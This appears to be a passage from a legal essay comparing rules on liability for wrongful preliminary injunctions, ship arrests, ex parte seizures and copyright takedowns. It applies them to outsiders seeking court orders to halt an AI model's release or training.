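The Nexus case also shows how hard it is to stop a launch at short notice. On June 6 Apple tried to add the Galaxy S III to its request, as Koh records in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2012). Koh turned Apple down on June 11, ten days before the phone was due to go on sale in the United States. To stop an AI release planned for later the same week, an outsider would need a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue without hearing from the developer but which usually lasts only days.

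### Brooks and Schwartz: letting the payer decide

Koh had found that Apple would probably win on the tablet patent, but the jury disagreed. In *Legal Uncertainty, Economic Efficiency, and the Preliminary Injunction Doctrine*, Brooks and Schwartz (2005) would give such forecasts much less weight. They distrust the defendant's own judgment because a defendant gets the full benefit of its conduct but discounts the harm to others by the chance that a court will find the conduct lawful.

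Richard Brooks's *Interlocutory Remedies* (2016) illustrates this with a contract. A seller has promised goods that are worth 100 to the buyer and would cost the seller 70 to supply. The buyer has already paid. There is a 50% chance that a court will find the seller bound, so the seller expects to pay 50 in damages for refusing. Refusing saves it 70, so it refuses, although delivery would create a net gain of 30.

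Brooks's version of the remedy is simple. The judge orders delivery if the buyer's claim has any chance of success at all and the buyer posts a bond equal to the seller's expected cost of complying. If the seller wins at trial, it collects that cost. The buyer then compares two amounts:

Without an order: 0.5 × 100 = 50

With an order: 100 − 0.5 × 70 = 65

The buyer asks for the order. If delivery cost 120, the order would be worth only 100 − 60 = 40 to the buyer, who would do better to wait and sue for damages. More generally, if V is the value of delivery and C is its cost, the buyer wants the order when

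V − (1 − P) × C > P × V

which simplifies to V > C. The probability of winning drops out. A judge does not need to estimate it, and the buyer asks for delivery only when it is worth more than it costs.

This would be very useful in a dispute over an AI release, where the law is unsettled and a judge has little basis for a forecast. But the result depends on assumptions that a capped bond or a catastrophic harm would violate. If the bond is lower than C, the buyer wants the order whenever V exceeds the bond. Apple's bond was $2.6 million, so Apple had reason to seek the order if halting the tablet was worth more than that to it, however much Samsung lost.

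The calculation also assumes that a plaintiff who waits can collect full damages later, which nobody could do for a pandemic. A plaintiff who gains nothing by waiting will want a halt whenever V exceeds (1 − P) × C. At even odds, it would seek a halt worth 100 to it that costs the defendant 150, because it expects to pay only 75. The plaintiff might therefore halt too often, but it might halt too seldom if it receives only a small share of the public benefit.

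Brooks also assumes that the plaintiff can pay, and he accepts that a judge who doubts this should take it into account. Leubsdorf's defence of the older approach is most convincing in these circumstances. If the bond does not make the plaintiff face the real losses, the judge must consider them, because nobody else can.

### Gains that the halting party keeps

Even a bond that covers the defendant's full loss may not discourage a competitor. Suppose a rival AI company halts a release for three months, gains $60 million from customers who would have chosen the new model, then loses at trial and pays the developer's full loss of $25 million. The rival is $35 million better off, so it would have asked for the halt even if it had known it would lose.

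Lichtman calls this kind of gain an irreparable benefit when a court cannot easily take it back. He would add such benefits to both sides of the formula:

P × (Hp + Bd) > (1 − P) × (Hd + Bp)

Bp is what the plaintiff irreversibly gains from a wrongful order, and Bd is what the defendant irreversibly gains from a wrongful refusal. In the earlier example, the $10 million bond tipped the decision towards granting the order, by 9 to 3.5. If a wrongful order would also bring the plaintiff $20 million worth of customers it would never have to give back, the right side becomes 0.7 × (5 + 20) = 17.5, so the judge should refuse the order unless the defendant has a large irreversible gain of its own.

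In reply, *The Relative Weight of Irreparable Benefits* (2007) accepts the additional terms but would give them less weight than losses. It argues that an undeserved gain is less troubling than an undeserved loss, and that judges are more likely to miscalculate the gain.

*Remedies for Wrongfully-issued Preliminary Injunctions* argues for another solution, which is to make the halting party surrender its profits after a wrongful halt. Lichtman observes that a court can often take away the proceeds of one party's actual sales more easily than it can estimate another's lost sales. This is harder when the wrongful halt caused only part of the gain, as it would be if an AI company attracted users during the halt partly because its own product had improved. Still, this remedy would discourage competitors without deterring a university laboratory, which has no profits from the halt to surrender,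 whereas a higher bond would burden both.

### What the order is for

Lichtman wants judges to rely mainly on their forecast of the merits, because he thinks it is more reliable than any estimate of irreparable losses or gains. Eric Brooks (2023) also gives priority to the merits. He points out that judges are often unsure who is right even after a full trial, yet few people think this uncertainty allows judges to decide the case by balancing hardships.

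Bray disagrees, arguing that preliminary injunctions serve different purposes. An order can preserve the court's options until trial, encourage the parties to settle by showing them how the judge sees the case, or bring the final decision forward. Only the merits matter for the last two purposes. When the aim is to preserve options, the merits matter because they affect how likely each irreparable loss is. Bray would still have judges turn away a plaintiff who cannot raise a serious legal question, but would otherwise have them give the merits less weight than they do now, because early forecasts rest on little evidence and judges tend to stick to a view once they have announced it.

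Releasing a model's weights resembles disclosing a trade secret, which is one of Bray's examples. The laboratory would still lose under *Winter*. Under Bray's approach, it would need a serious legal question and a comparison of irreparable losses that favoured it, and its 1% risk would at least enter that comparison.

Bray also thinks judges should issue more orders with an end date, and should ask the parties to name events that would show whether to extend or lift them. Koh could have made the tablet ban expire if the jury found no infringement, which would have spared Samsung the last five weeks of the ban. A judge who halted an AI release could tie the order's end date to the completion of specified tests.

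Bray sees some value in letting a new government rule take effect while it is being challenged, because people then learn what it does. That argument is much weaker for a published model, because people may learn what it does too late to use that knowledge.

A defendant can sometimes avoid a halt by posting what Bray calls a no-injunction bond, which pays the plaintiff if the plaintiff wins at trial. This might have suited the tablet dispute, since Samsung could have kept selling while setting money aside for Apple. An AI developer could offer the same bond to a competitor who alleged patent infringement, but not convincingly to people who feared its model could cause a pandemic.

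## Full liability for wrongful injunctions in England and Germany

In England, a company that wins an interim injunction (the English name for a preliminary injunction) usually faces unlimited liability if the order proves to have been a mistake. Before granting the order, the judge normally asks the company for an undertaking in damages, which is a promise to pay the other side's losses in that event. Lord Mance (2013) says in *The Financial Services Authority v Sinaloa Gold plc and others* that judges have asked private claimants for this promise since the first half of the nineteenth century. A claimant has to pay even if it acted honestly and had a reasonable case. But because the promise is made to the court, a judge can refuse to enforce it if the defendant's own conduct would make payment unfair.

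The promise can also protect people outside the dispute. In a case from the early 1980s, a claimant froze cargo and fuel aboard a ship in the Welsh port of Barry, and the judge made the claimant cover any income the port authority lost as a result.

### The American Cyanamid test

English judges follow *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975) when deciding whether to grant an interim injunction. The claimant must first show that there is a serious question to be tried, which is much easier than showing the probable success that *Winter* requires. The judge then considers whether damages after trial would make up for the claimant's loss. If they would, and the defendant could pay them, there is normally no injunction. Otherwise the judge considers whether the claimant's undertaking would make up for the defendant's loss and whether the claimant could pay. If so, a strong defence is no reason to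 refuse the injunction. When money might not make up for the loss on either side, the judge weighs everything else, with some preference for leaving things as they are, and considers the strength of each side's case last.

This is close to Brooks and Schwartz's proposal to rely on payment instead of a forecast of who would win at trial. The university laboratory might therefore have a better chance of getting an injunction in England than under *Winter*. It would need an arguable legal claim and evidence that the danger was real.

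The undertaking would be the developer's main difficulty, because a promise to pay damages gives it no protection if the claimant cannot pay. The judge can make the claimant put up money to back the promise, which English lawyers call fortification. A developer would have to ask for this while the halt lasted. Simmons & Simmons' *High Court rules out fortification of cross-undertakings* reports a ruling that a court cannot order fortification after the injunction has ended. A claimant with little money may still get an injunction. In *Allen v Jambo Holdings* (1980), the Court of Appeal let a widow on legal aid keep a freezing order even though her undertaking was worth little.

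### Pricing sales that never happened

In October 2010 AstraZeneca obtained an interim injunction that stopped two companies from launching Emozul, a cheaper version of its stomach drug Nexium. Krka, a Slovenian manufacturer, had designed Emozul to avoid AstraZeneca's patent, and its British distributor, Consilient, was days away from launching it. The following July, another company won a judgment that its own version of the drug did not infringe the patent. AstraZeneca accepted that its case against Emozul could not succeed either, and the injunction ended two weeks later.

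Emozul went on sale in September 2011, but by then other cheap versions were arriving and prices were falling. AstraZeneca put the damages at about £6 million, and the two companies put them at about £32 million. Mr Justice Sales (2014), in *Astrazeneca AB & Anor v KRKA, DD Novo Mesto & Anor*, had to work out how well Emozul would have sold with almost a year's head start.

English courts assess these losses as if the claimant had signed a contract not to prevent the sales and then broken it. The halted party must first prove that it had a real chance of making a profit. The judge then estimates what would have happened and reduces the award to reflect the uncertainty.

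Published data showed the amount of the drug that doctors had prescribed, so Sales only needed to estimate Emozul's share. The main witnesses were the pharmacists who advised local health trusts on cheaper prescribing. Emozul would have been 25% cheaper than Nexium, and a saving of about £50,000 was generally enough for a trust to consider a switch.

| Part of the market | What would probably have happened | Reduction for uncertainty |
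|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland's health board | A prompt switch, with Emozul taking 70% of prescriptions within a year | 20% |
| Trusts saving over £100,000 a year | 90% of trusts switch; uptake reaches about 80% after a year | 20% |
| Trusts saving £50,000 to £100,000 | At least 75% of trusts switch; same uptake | 20% |
| Trusts saving less | 40% of this market switches; uptake reaches 50% over a year | 20% |
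| Doctors who dispense drugs themselves | 50% of this market switches within about six months | 20% |
| Nursing homes and other secondary care | Consilient wins the contracts it planned to bid for | 10% |

In Northern Ireland, for example, the companies could in effect claim for 56% of the market (0.7 × 0.8) by the end of the first year. The accountants then deducted the planned launch costs and what Emozul actually earned. According to *AstraZeneca AB & Anor v KRKA dd Novo Mesto & Anor* (2015), by the barristers' chambers 8 New Square, the award came to more than £27 million and the Court of Appeal upheld it. The award was the largest the Patents Court had ever made for a wrongful injunction.

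The estimate may have been too high. In December 2009 Consilient had expected to win only 25% of the market over three years. AstraZeneca's economist argued that people exaggerate how strongly they would respond to a hypothetical saving, but Mr Justice Sales preferred to judge the witnesses for himself. He had some reason to trust them, because Consilient had consulted six pharmacists in August 2010, before there was any claim for damages, and all six had said they would switch.

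English judges also tend to resolve doubts against the party that obtained the halt. Sales followed an earlier drug case, *Servier v Apotex* (2008), in which Mr Justice Norris reasoned that Servier could hardly complain that Apotex's losses were too difficult to calculate, because it had argued for its injunction on the basis that they would be easier to calculate than its own. An outsider who used the same argument to halt an AI release would have little room to dispute the developer's estimate later. That estimate could be less reliable than the one for Emozul, because there may be no equivalent of the prescription data for estimating demand for a new model.

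### When a wrongful halt still pays

Like a bond that covers the whole loss, uncapped liability can leave a competitor with a profit from a wrongful halt. Servier accepted that its profits during the injunction significantly exceeded the most it could owe Apotex. This can easily happen when the halted party planned to charge less. Suppose a patent holder sells a drug for £20 a pack, and a rival would take a million of those sales at £15. Ignoring production costs, a halt has these effects:

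Patent holder keeps: £20 million

Rival loses: £15 million

Health service loses: £5 million

If the patent holder compensates only the rival, it is £5 million better off despite losing the case, but that gain disappears if it also compensates the health service. Northern Ireland's health board brought a claim of this kind against AstraZeneca. Mr Justice Sales thought that switching to Emozul would have saved the board about £1.7 million a year.

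Norris suggested that a court might sometimes base the payment on the halting party's gain instead, although the Court of Appeal had rejected a general right to recover such gains. Covering customers' losses has a similar effect on a competitor that would profit from a halt. It could also greatly increase what a university laboratory would have to pay, since thousands of businesses might have planned to use the halted model.

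### German liability without a promise

In Germany, a statute imposes the duty to pay, whether or not a judge asks for an undertaking. Under section 945 of the Code of Civil Procedure, whoever obtained an interim order must pay for the damage its enforcement caused if the order proves to have been unjustified from the outset. The halted party does not have to prove fault. A German consumer group that tried to halt Meta's AI training in 2025 would ordinarily have taken on this risk if it had won.

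The halting party is liable for enforcing the order, not for merely obtaining it. It usually has a month to serve the order on the other side, and it generally owes nothing for the halt if it doesn't serve the order in that time, so it can reconsider after hearing the judge's view of the case. If it enforces the order but then misses a court deadline for starting the main lawsuit, it can owe damages even if it might have won.

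Whether a halt was "unjustified from the outset" would depend on the duty that AI law placed on developers. If the law banned only dangerous models and tests later showed that Friday's model was harmless, the laboratory would never have had a right to the halt and would have to pay. But if the law banned releasing any model before certain tests were complete, the halt would have been justified whatever the tests showed. Legislators could therefore protect careful outsiders by banning the release of untested models, without weakening the compensation rule.

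### Two European rulings

European Union law sets minimum rules on compensation for interim orders in intellectual property disputes. Article 9(7) of a 2004 enforcement directive requires national courts to be able to award "appropriate compensation" for harm from such an order. This power applies if a court revokes the order, if the order lapses because of something the applicant did or failed to do, or if there turns out to have been no infringement. The article does not mention fault, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has twice considered whether fault matters.

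In the first case, Bayer obtained orders that kept contraceptives sold by two companies, Richter and Exeltis, off the Hungarian market for less than two months in 2011, until an appeal court set the orders aside for procedural defects. Hungarian authorities later declared Bayer's patent invalid. Bayer argued that the companies had caused their own losses by selling products its patent covered, and Hungarian law denied compensation to people who failed to take ordinary care to avoid a loss.

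In *Bayer v Richter Gedeon* (2019), the CJEU accepted such a rule as long as national courts considered all the circumstances, including whether Bayer had abused the procedure. The judges reasoned that a company selling a product despite a patent can create a risk of irreparable harm, so a later finding that the patent is invalid does not by itself make the request for an order unjustified. They also worried that automatic liability would discourage patent owners from seeking orders.

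Finland had a stricter rule. Mylan had won contracts to supply an HIV drug to two Finnish health districts when Gilead obtained an order that stopped the sales for almost 16 months. A court later annulled the certificate that protected Gilead's drug, and Mylan claimed about €2.4 million. Finnish law made Gilead strictly liable, meaning liable even without fault. Bird & Bird's *Strict liability in preliminary injunction proceedings* reports that Advocate General Szpunar, an adviser to the CJEU, thought EU law ruled out liability that took no account of the circumstances.

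In *Mylan AB contre Gilead Sciences Finland Oy* (2024), the CJEU disagreed with him and held that each country may choose between strict liability and liability for fault. Because Gilead had obtained the order without having to prove infringement conclusively, the court thought it fair that Mylan should not have to prove fault. The applicant's risk in enforcing an order also matches the defendant's risk in selling a product that may infringe. The Finnish courts could reduce the payment if the defendant had contributed to its own loss, which the CJEU thought would limit any deterrent effect on patent owners.

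The legal blog Comparative Patent Remedies (2024) calls the compromise puzzling, since strict liability would not normally depend on the circumstances. It argues that full compensation is acceptable whenever a patent proves invalid, and criticizes the idea that a company might receive less because it launched before the dispute was settled.

That criticism is persuasive when a company has only sold a product it was entitled to sell. A reduction makes more sense when the halted party could have avoided the halt. If an AI developer refused to share test results that would have satisfied the laboratory, a court could reasonably make the developer bear part of the loss. Developers would then have a reason to disclose evidence before anyone went to court.

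### Whether full liability deters claimants

The two CJEU judgments treat deterrence differently, but neither contains figures on how often patent owners seek or enforce interim orders under each rule. Comparative Patent Remedies expects patent owners to be somewhat more cautious in countries like Finland. Wolters Kluwer's *The CJEU judgment of 11 January 2024 in Gilead v. Mylan* (2024) asks whether they will move their cases to the Unified Patent Court, which serves many EU countries. Testing these predictions would require comparing similar disputes under different rules.

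The number of damages awards is also a poor guide to how many halts were wrongful, because parties can settle claims for damages privately. 8 New Square's *AstraZeneca AB & Anor v KRKA, DD Novo Mesto & Anor* (2014) describes the Emozul dispute as one of the few patent claims of this kind that had reached judgment.

Large drug companies continue to take the risk. In March 2024 Bayer gave an undertaking in order to obtain an injunction against Sandoz and other makers of a blood thinner, according to a judgment published by The National Archives. A year later, despite the £27 million bill from an earlier injunction, AstraZeneca asked the same court for an interim injunction against another drug company in *Astrazeneca AB & Anor v Glenmark Pharmaceuticals Europe Limited* (Tappin, 2025).

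### Why English public authorities are usually excused

English courts usually let public authorities halt people without giving an undertaking. In the leading case, *Hoffmann-La Roche* (1975), the government had capped the prices of certain tranquillizers and wanted an injunction to make the company comply. The company argued the cap was invalid. The House of Lords, then the highest court, granted the injunction without an undertaking because the government was enforcing the law.

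In *Sinaloa Gold*, the Supreme Court applied the same approach to the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator. The regulator had frozen the assets of a company it accused of selling shares illegally, including six accounts at Barclays. It agreed to pay the bank's costs of complying with the order but not its other losses. Mance accepted that limit. He reasoned that a private claimant chooses to sue for its own benefit, whereas a regulator often has a duty to act and a limited budget. Fear of large claims might stop it from doing its job. English law also generally gives no damages for mistaken official decisions unless the officials acted maliciously or breached human rights.

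Mance rejected the common argument that the authority should be exempt because its case looks strong, since an authority that will almost certainly win has little reason to fear having to pay. In *Hoffmann-La Roche*, Lord Wilberforce dissented because the government was also a customer. If the price cap proved invalid, the National Health Service would have bought drugs too cheaply during the case and kept the savings.

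The state could compensate the company from general taxation, which would address the reasonable concern about deterrence because the regulator's budget would not be at risk. Lord Diplock objected in *Hoffmann-La Roche* that taxpayers would bear the cost, but without compensation, a company that did nothing wrong bears it for the taxpayers' benefit. A state fund would make regulators less careful than if they paid from their own budgets, but no less careful than they are under the exemption.

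Diplock thought the exemption from giving undertakings should not extend to private people who sue in the Attorney General's name to enforce public rights. The laboratory would therefore risk an uncapped bill by seeking a halt that a regulator could probably obtain without that risk. If a regulator had the power to stop Friday's release, the laboratory would do better to take its evidence to the regulator than to court.

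## Wrongful seizure: ships, counterfeit goods and trade secrets

In England, a private claimant who wants to stop a ship doesn't have to give an uncapped undertaking. Creditors, crews and cargo owners can have a ship held in port, which lawyers call arresting it, and they owe damages only if they acted in bad faith or with gross negligence. The Court of Appeal kept that rule in *Stallion Eight Shipping Co. S.A. v NatWest Markets PLC* (Etherton, Gross and Flaux, 2018), when the owner of the Alkyon asked for more protection.

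### Arresting a ship and getting it back

A bank had lent the Alkyon's owner $15.7 million against a mortgage on the ship. In March 2018 the bank valued the ship at $15.25 million, too little to satisfy the loan agreement, and asked for another $1.75 million in security. The owner produced higher valuations. In June the bank demanded the whole loan back and applied the same day for a warrant to arrest the ship. The Admiralty Marshal, a court officer, arrested the ship when it reached the Tyne eleven days later.

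The bank got the warrant by filling in two forms, in which it described the claim and the ship and promised to pay the marshal's expenses. A claimant who completes the forms correctly is entitled to a warrant, so no judge considered whether the bank was likely to win. The claimant does not have to disclose facts that help the ship's owner.

An owner normally frees its ship by giving security, usually a guarantee to pay the claimant if the claim succeeds. The guarantee has to cover the most the claimant could reasonably argue for, plus interest and legal costs. A P&I club, a mutual insurer for shipowners' liabilities, often provides it in a letter. Insurers commonly do this before anyone arrests the ship. In 2017 claimants started 165 cases in the Admiralty Court, but the marshal made only 10 arrests and sold 3 ships.

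The Alkyon's owner could not get a letter from its club, because the clubs do not insure disputes over loans. The owner said it lost $11,350 in hire for each day the ship was under arrest, of which $3,500 to $4,000 would have been profit. Its real loss could have been close to the full $11,350, since an owner may still have to pay many of an idle ship's expenses. At that rate, a three-month arrest would cost about $1 million.

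An owner can also enter a "caution" in a court register before any arrest by promising to respond to a claim and give security. A claimant may still arrest the ship, but a judge can then lift the arrest and order the claimant to pay compensation.

### The wrong ship

The English rule on damages comes from *The Evangelismos* (1858), a case described in Berlingieri's *Liability for the Wrongful Arrest of Ships* (2020). One night on the Thames, a ship ran into the Hind, which was at anchor, and kept going. The next day a search party found the Evangelismos in a dock with a damaged bow, and the Hind's side had it arrested, but it was the wrong ship. The Evangelismos's owners claimed damages for a detention of nearly three months and got nothing, because the Hind's side had honestly believed, with some reason, that it had found the ship responsible.

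At the time, a claimant had to arrest a ship to start a case against it in the Admiralty Court, so making claimants pay for every failed arrest would have meant making them pay damages for losing a lawsuit. Reforms in the 1870s and 1880s let claimants start a case without an arrest, but the rule on damages survived.

Shipowners occasionally meet the test. Harris (2019) describes a Singapore case in which several banks had the ship Vasiliy Golovnin arrested, although a court in Lomé had already disposed of their claim and they had enough security. The banks did not tell the Singapore court important facts. The judges concluded that the banks could not have honestly believed in their claim and held them liable.

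### Why the bank gave no undertaking

The Alkyon's owner asked the court to release the ship unless the bank promised to pay for a wrongful arrest. Claimants make a similar promise when they obtain a freezing order, an injunction that stops a defendant from disposing of its assets. The owner did not challenge the 1858 rule directly.

Etherton and colleagues agreed with much of the criticism of the existing law, which can leave shipowners with large losses from unfounded arrests and has lost its original justification. A ship arrest now has much the same purpose as a freezing order and can be harsher, because a freezing order usually lets the defendant keep paying ordinary business expenses.

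The judges refused to require the undertaking mainly because of its likely effect on other cases. Almost every arrest causes a loss, so judges would soon be asking for undertakings routinely. Sailors owed wages might not dare to make an open-ended promise, even if their claim was good. Insurers might become slower to write the letters that make most arrests unnecessary, because they could no longer be sure an arrest would last. The judges also saw no sign that the shipping industry wanted a change, and thought a court should find out the industry's views before making one.

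The owner also lost on the narrower ground that it had not shown that its shareholders were unable to provide security. If the judges had looked only at the company that owned the Alkyon and had no other assets, they would have rewarded shipping groups for putting each ship in a separate company with no money.

The concern about sailors is a good reason to exempt sailors, but not to exempt a bank. The industry's apparent contentment is more persuasive, though it may not apply to AI. A shipowner can arrest another's ship as well as have its own arrested, as the Hind's case shows, and insurers deal with many of the claims. An AI developer would have little use for a right to halt releases unless it wanted to halt a rival's.

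### Between bad faith and automatic liability

Sir Bernard Eder, an English judge, had campaigned for more than 20 years to make claimants pay more often. He considered a ship's arrest wrongful whenever the claimant lost or abandoned the claim behind it. Martin Davies, a professor of maritime law at Tulane University, replied that this would leave only the largest or most obvious claims worth bringing. He also argued that nobody had found a workable standard between bad faith and automatic liability. Eder answered that an undertaking was such a standard, because a judge can decide not to enforce it.

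Several countries already use intermediate rules. *Study Relating to Liability for Wrongful Arrest* (Sheppard, 2018) collects answers from national associations and was prepared for the Comité Maritime International (CMI), which works to unify maritime law. The table applies some of the national rules to the Friday example, assuming the laboratory halts the release and the model turns out to be harmless.

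| When the halting party pays | Where | What the laboratory would owe |
|---|---|---|
| It acted in bad faith or with gross negligence | UK, US, Canada, Hong Kong | Nothing, if it honestly believed its results and was not grossly careless |
| It acted unreasonably and without good cause | Australia, Nigeria | Nothing, if its tests gave it a good reason |
| Its claim failed, which can create a presumption of negligence | Japan | Damages, unless it shows good faith and reasonable grounds |
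| Its claim failed | Germany, Spain, Finland, Poland, Croatia, Russia | Damages |

Germany applies section 945, which also covers its other interim orders. Etherton and colleagues quote figures from the 38 associations that answered the CMI. Nine, none of them in a common-law country, reported strict liability. Ten said their law required proof of negligence, and 14 said it required some other culpable behaviour. The survey compared laws, not numbers of arrests, so it doesn't show whether Davies was right about deterrence.

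The Japanese rule would suit the laboratory's situation quite well. The developer cannot easily prove what the laboratory knew or how carefully it ran its tests, but the laboratory can produce its own records. A careful laboratory would pay nothing, and a rival with no real evidence would struggle to rebut the presumption.

Countries also differ on whether the claimant must put up money in advance, which maritime lawyers call counter-security, to cover the owner's losses. Eleven of the 38 required it, 13 left it to the judge and 13 did not require it. Sheppard reports that Spain requires at least 15% of the claim, Korea 10% and Japan, for one kind of arrest, about a third.

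These percentages apply to the amount claimed, which may have little to do with the owner's loss. For the bank's claim of about $13.5 million, the Spanish minimum would have been about $2 million, enough for nearly six months of the Alkyon's hire. For a $100,000 claim over unpaid supplies, the minimum would be $15,000, or little more than one day's hire. An outsider worried about a dangerous model may not be claiming any money, so counter-security for an AI halt would have to be based on the developer's likely losses.

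In Croatia, a claimant that cannot offer initial evidence for its claim may still have a ship arrested by providing counter-security, much as Brooks and Schwartz proposed for injunctions.

### Article 6

International agreement is limited. At a conference in 1952, the Scandinavian countries wanted to make counter-security compulsory, while the British delegates objected even to letting judges ask for it. The conference rejected the Scandinavian proposal by fifteen votes to five and left both liability and security to the law of the country where the arrest takes place.

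Article 6 of the 1999 Arrest Convention goes a little further by allowing a court to make the claimant give security for losses the claimant may have to pay for, including those from a "wrongful or unjustified" arrest or a demand for too much security. But it does not define a wrongful arrest. Berlingieri points out that a convention cannot produce uniform rules if each country applies its own test. Only 12 states had joined by December 2019, and the UK was not among them. The CMI sent out a second questionnaire to see whether countries wanted more uniformity, but its *Arrest/Attachment of Ships* page lists only four replies.

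### Seizing goods and secrets without warning

Two U.S. federal laws let a private company have property seized before its opponent knows there is a lawsuit. The Lanham Act, the main federal trademark law, covers counterfeit goods, and its seizure rules are in the U.S. Code's *Injunctive relief* section. The *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* covers stolen trade secrets. Under both, the judge hears only from the applicant and must find that the other side would hide, move or destroy the property if it had notice.

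Congress added many safeguards to make up for the missing side of the argument.

| Safeguard | Counterfeit goods | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Need for a seizure | No milder order would be adequate | Extraordinary circumstances, and the other side would evade an ordinary order |
| Evidence | The applicant will probably prove its case and faces immediate, irreparable injury | The same |
| Harm to third parties | No separate test | The applicant's harm must substantially outweigh it |
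| Security | An amount the judge considers adequate | The same, but it does not limit what third parties can recover |
| People carrying out the seizure | Law enforcement officers | Law enforcement officers, with help from a neutral expert if needed; the applicant must stay away |
| Custody | The court keeps the goods and protects confidential records | The court keeps the material and normally keeps storage devices offline until the hearing |
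| Hearing | 10 to 15 days after the order, in most cases | Within 7 days, unless the people affected agree to another date |

At the hearing, the applicant must justify the seizure again, with the target present. If it fails, the judge must lift or change the order. The Lanham Act also keeps the order and supporting papers sealed until the target has had a chance to contest them. Both statutes require judges to protect the target from publicity by the applicant, because an applicant might otherwise damage a competitor's reputation even if it lost a week later.

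Under the Lanham Act, anyone harmed by a wrongful seizure can sue the applicant for lost profits, the cost of materials and lost goodwill. The judge can add punitive damages if the applicant acted in bad faith, and awards reasonable legal fees unless there are extenuating circumstances. The trade-secret statute adopts the same remedies and extends them to excessive seizures, in which officers take more than they should. Neither statute defines "wrongful". In English ship arrests, an owner must prove bad faith or gross negligence to recover anything, whereas under the American statutes bad faith increases the damages.

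The seizure clause was the most controversial part of the 2016 statute, according to IPWatchdog's *Handle with Care* (2016), and Congress weakened it because of concerns about abuse. The statute requires regular reports on the theft of American trade secrets abroad, but none on how often companies request seizures or judges grant them. Without those numbers, it is hard to tell whether the safeguards mainly stop abusive requests or also discourage legitimate ones. A law on AI halts could avoid this problem by requiring courts to publish how many halts are requested and granted.

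### Security, deadlines and custody in an AI halt

Releasing a ship against security works because the claimant wants money, and a reliable guarantee protects its claim as well as the ship does. Money would not satisfy the laboratory, but the developer could offer a different kind of security by keeping the weights on its own servers, selling supervised access and publishing only after the tests. For this to be as quick as releasing a ship, the law would have to let the developer resume work once it accepted standard restrictions, without a long argument over the danger.

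For a training run, this depends on what the outsider fears. If they fear people will misuse the finished model, the developer could keep training and promise not to release the model until someone has tested it. That promise would not help if the model might do harm during training, for example by breaking into other computers.

Developers could also have something like the shipowner's caution, such as a registered promise to announce releases a month ahead and give independent testers access. Outsiders could still ask for a halt, but those who had ignored the chance to test would risk paying compensation.

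Short deadlines would be useful for both releases and training runs. In the earlier illustration, a three-month delay caused a loss of 10. If the loss grows evenly, a one-week halt would cause a loss of less than 1. Training runs can be much more expensive to interrupt. Pausing a run that uses 100,000 chips, each rented for $2 an hour, would waste $4.8 million a day, more than 400 times the Alkyon's daily hire, unless the developer found other work for the chips. If the tests take three months, a hearing within a week could not establish whether a model is dangerous, but it could establish whether the evidence justifies the tests.

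The case for acting without notice is much stronger for a release than for a training run. A developer who learned that the laboratory was going to court could publish the weights the same day. If a training run will last for weeks, a judge has time to hear both sides, and the developer can usually save its progress and continue later.

Neutral custody would be harder to apply to AI models. Officers who seize a ship or a crate of fake handbags prevent the owner from using it, but a developer can keep other copies of its weights, so a court would still have to forbid publication. Moving the weights to a courthouse would also create another opportunity to steal them. The trade-secret statute's provision for a neutral expert is more useful. The expert signs a confidentiality agreement, has no connection to the applicant, and could test the model on the developer's own machines, so that a rival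 could not use a halt to inspect it.

With these protections, lawmakers could reasonably be more lenient about damages for short halts. They might make the laboratory that requested the halt pay for the first week only if it acted in bad faith or with gross negligence, and apply the Japanese presumption to any longer halt. The developer would then lose a week to an honest mistake, but a rival seeking three months of delay would have to defend its reasons or pay damages.

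A rival might try to avoid this by requesting a series of cheap one-week halts. The 1999 *International Convention on Arrest of Ships* generally forbids arresting a ship again for the same claim after its owner has given security. An AI law would need a broader rule that also barred other outsiders from obtaining another halt over the same danger.

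## Copyright takedowns: a cheap stop right with almost no penalty for misuse

An American copyright owner only has to fill in a form to get a video taken off YouTube, and no judge looks at the claim before the video comes down. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 created this procedure, called notice and takedown, as a cheaper alternative to suing over material that users post online. A claimant who wants to arrest a ship, by contrast, has to apply to a court and promise to pay the marshal's expenses.

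### From notice to restoration

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* sets out the steps.

1. The copyright owner sends the platform a notice that identifies the work and the copy, and states a good-faith belief that nobody authorized the use. The owner doesn't need a lawyer or a registered copyright.

2. The platform removes the material "expeditiously" and tells the user who posted it.

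3. The user may send a counter-notice, which states under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. It must give the user's name and address and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court.

4. The platform restores the material 10 to 14 business days later, unless the owner reports that it has sued the user.

A user who is in the right and replies within the hour therefore loses two to three weeks. The oaths are also unequal, because the user swears to a belief about the dispute itself, while the complainant swears only to being the owner or the owner's agent.

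The law doesn't require a platform to remove anything, but a platform that follows the takedown procedure gets a safe harbor, so copyright owners cannot collect damages from it for what its users post. A platform that ignores a valid notice risks statutory damages large enough to ruin a small company, while one that removes a lawful video usually loses one video among a great many. To keep its protection, a platform must also close the accounts of repeat infringers, so a few notices can shut down a whole channel.

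### What counts as a false notice

Under section 512(f) of the act, anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material infringes copyright owes damages, costs and legal fees to the people harmed. An honest mistake brings no penalty, however careless it was. Even the English rule on ship arrests is stricter, because it covers gross negligence as well as bad faith.

In February 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her small children dancing in the kitchen to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". Universal Music, which enforced Prince's copyrights, had a legal assistant search YouTube every day for videos that featured his songs. The assistant put Lenz's video on a list of more than 200 videos, and YouTube removed it in June. Universal objected to her first counter-notice because she had not sworn it properly. She found lawyers who worked for free, sent another, and got the video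 back about six weeks after YouTube removed it.

Lenz sued under section 512(f), arguing that her video was a fair use, which is copying that the law allows without permission. Whether a use is fair depends on such things as its purpose, how much it takes and whether it hurts the market for the original. In *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that copyright owners must consider fair use, which Universal's guidelines had not mentioned, before they send a notice. But it also held that an owner only has to believe sincerely that the use is not fair, even if that belief is unreasonable.

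A user can also win by proving that the owner deliberately avoided learning whether the use was fair, but must show that the owner already thought there was a high probability that it was. Lenz had no such evidence. This argument is therefore hard to use against an owner who knows nothing about fair use. More than eight years after Lenz sued, the judges left it to a jury to decide whether Universal had considered fair use at all.

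Judge Milan Smith, dissenting in part, would have held Universal liable without a trial. He reasoned that someone who knows they have not looked into a question also knows they have no basis for claiming a belief about it. Like the Japanese presumption for ship arrests, his rule would make a rival AI company liable if it alleged a danger it had never investigated.

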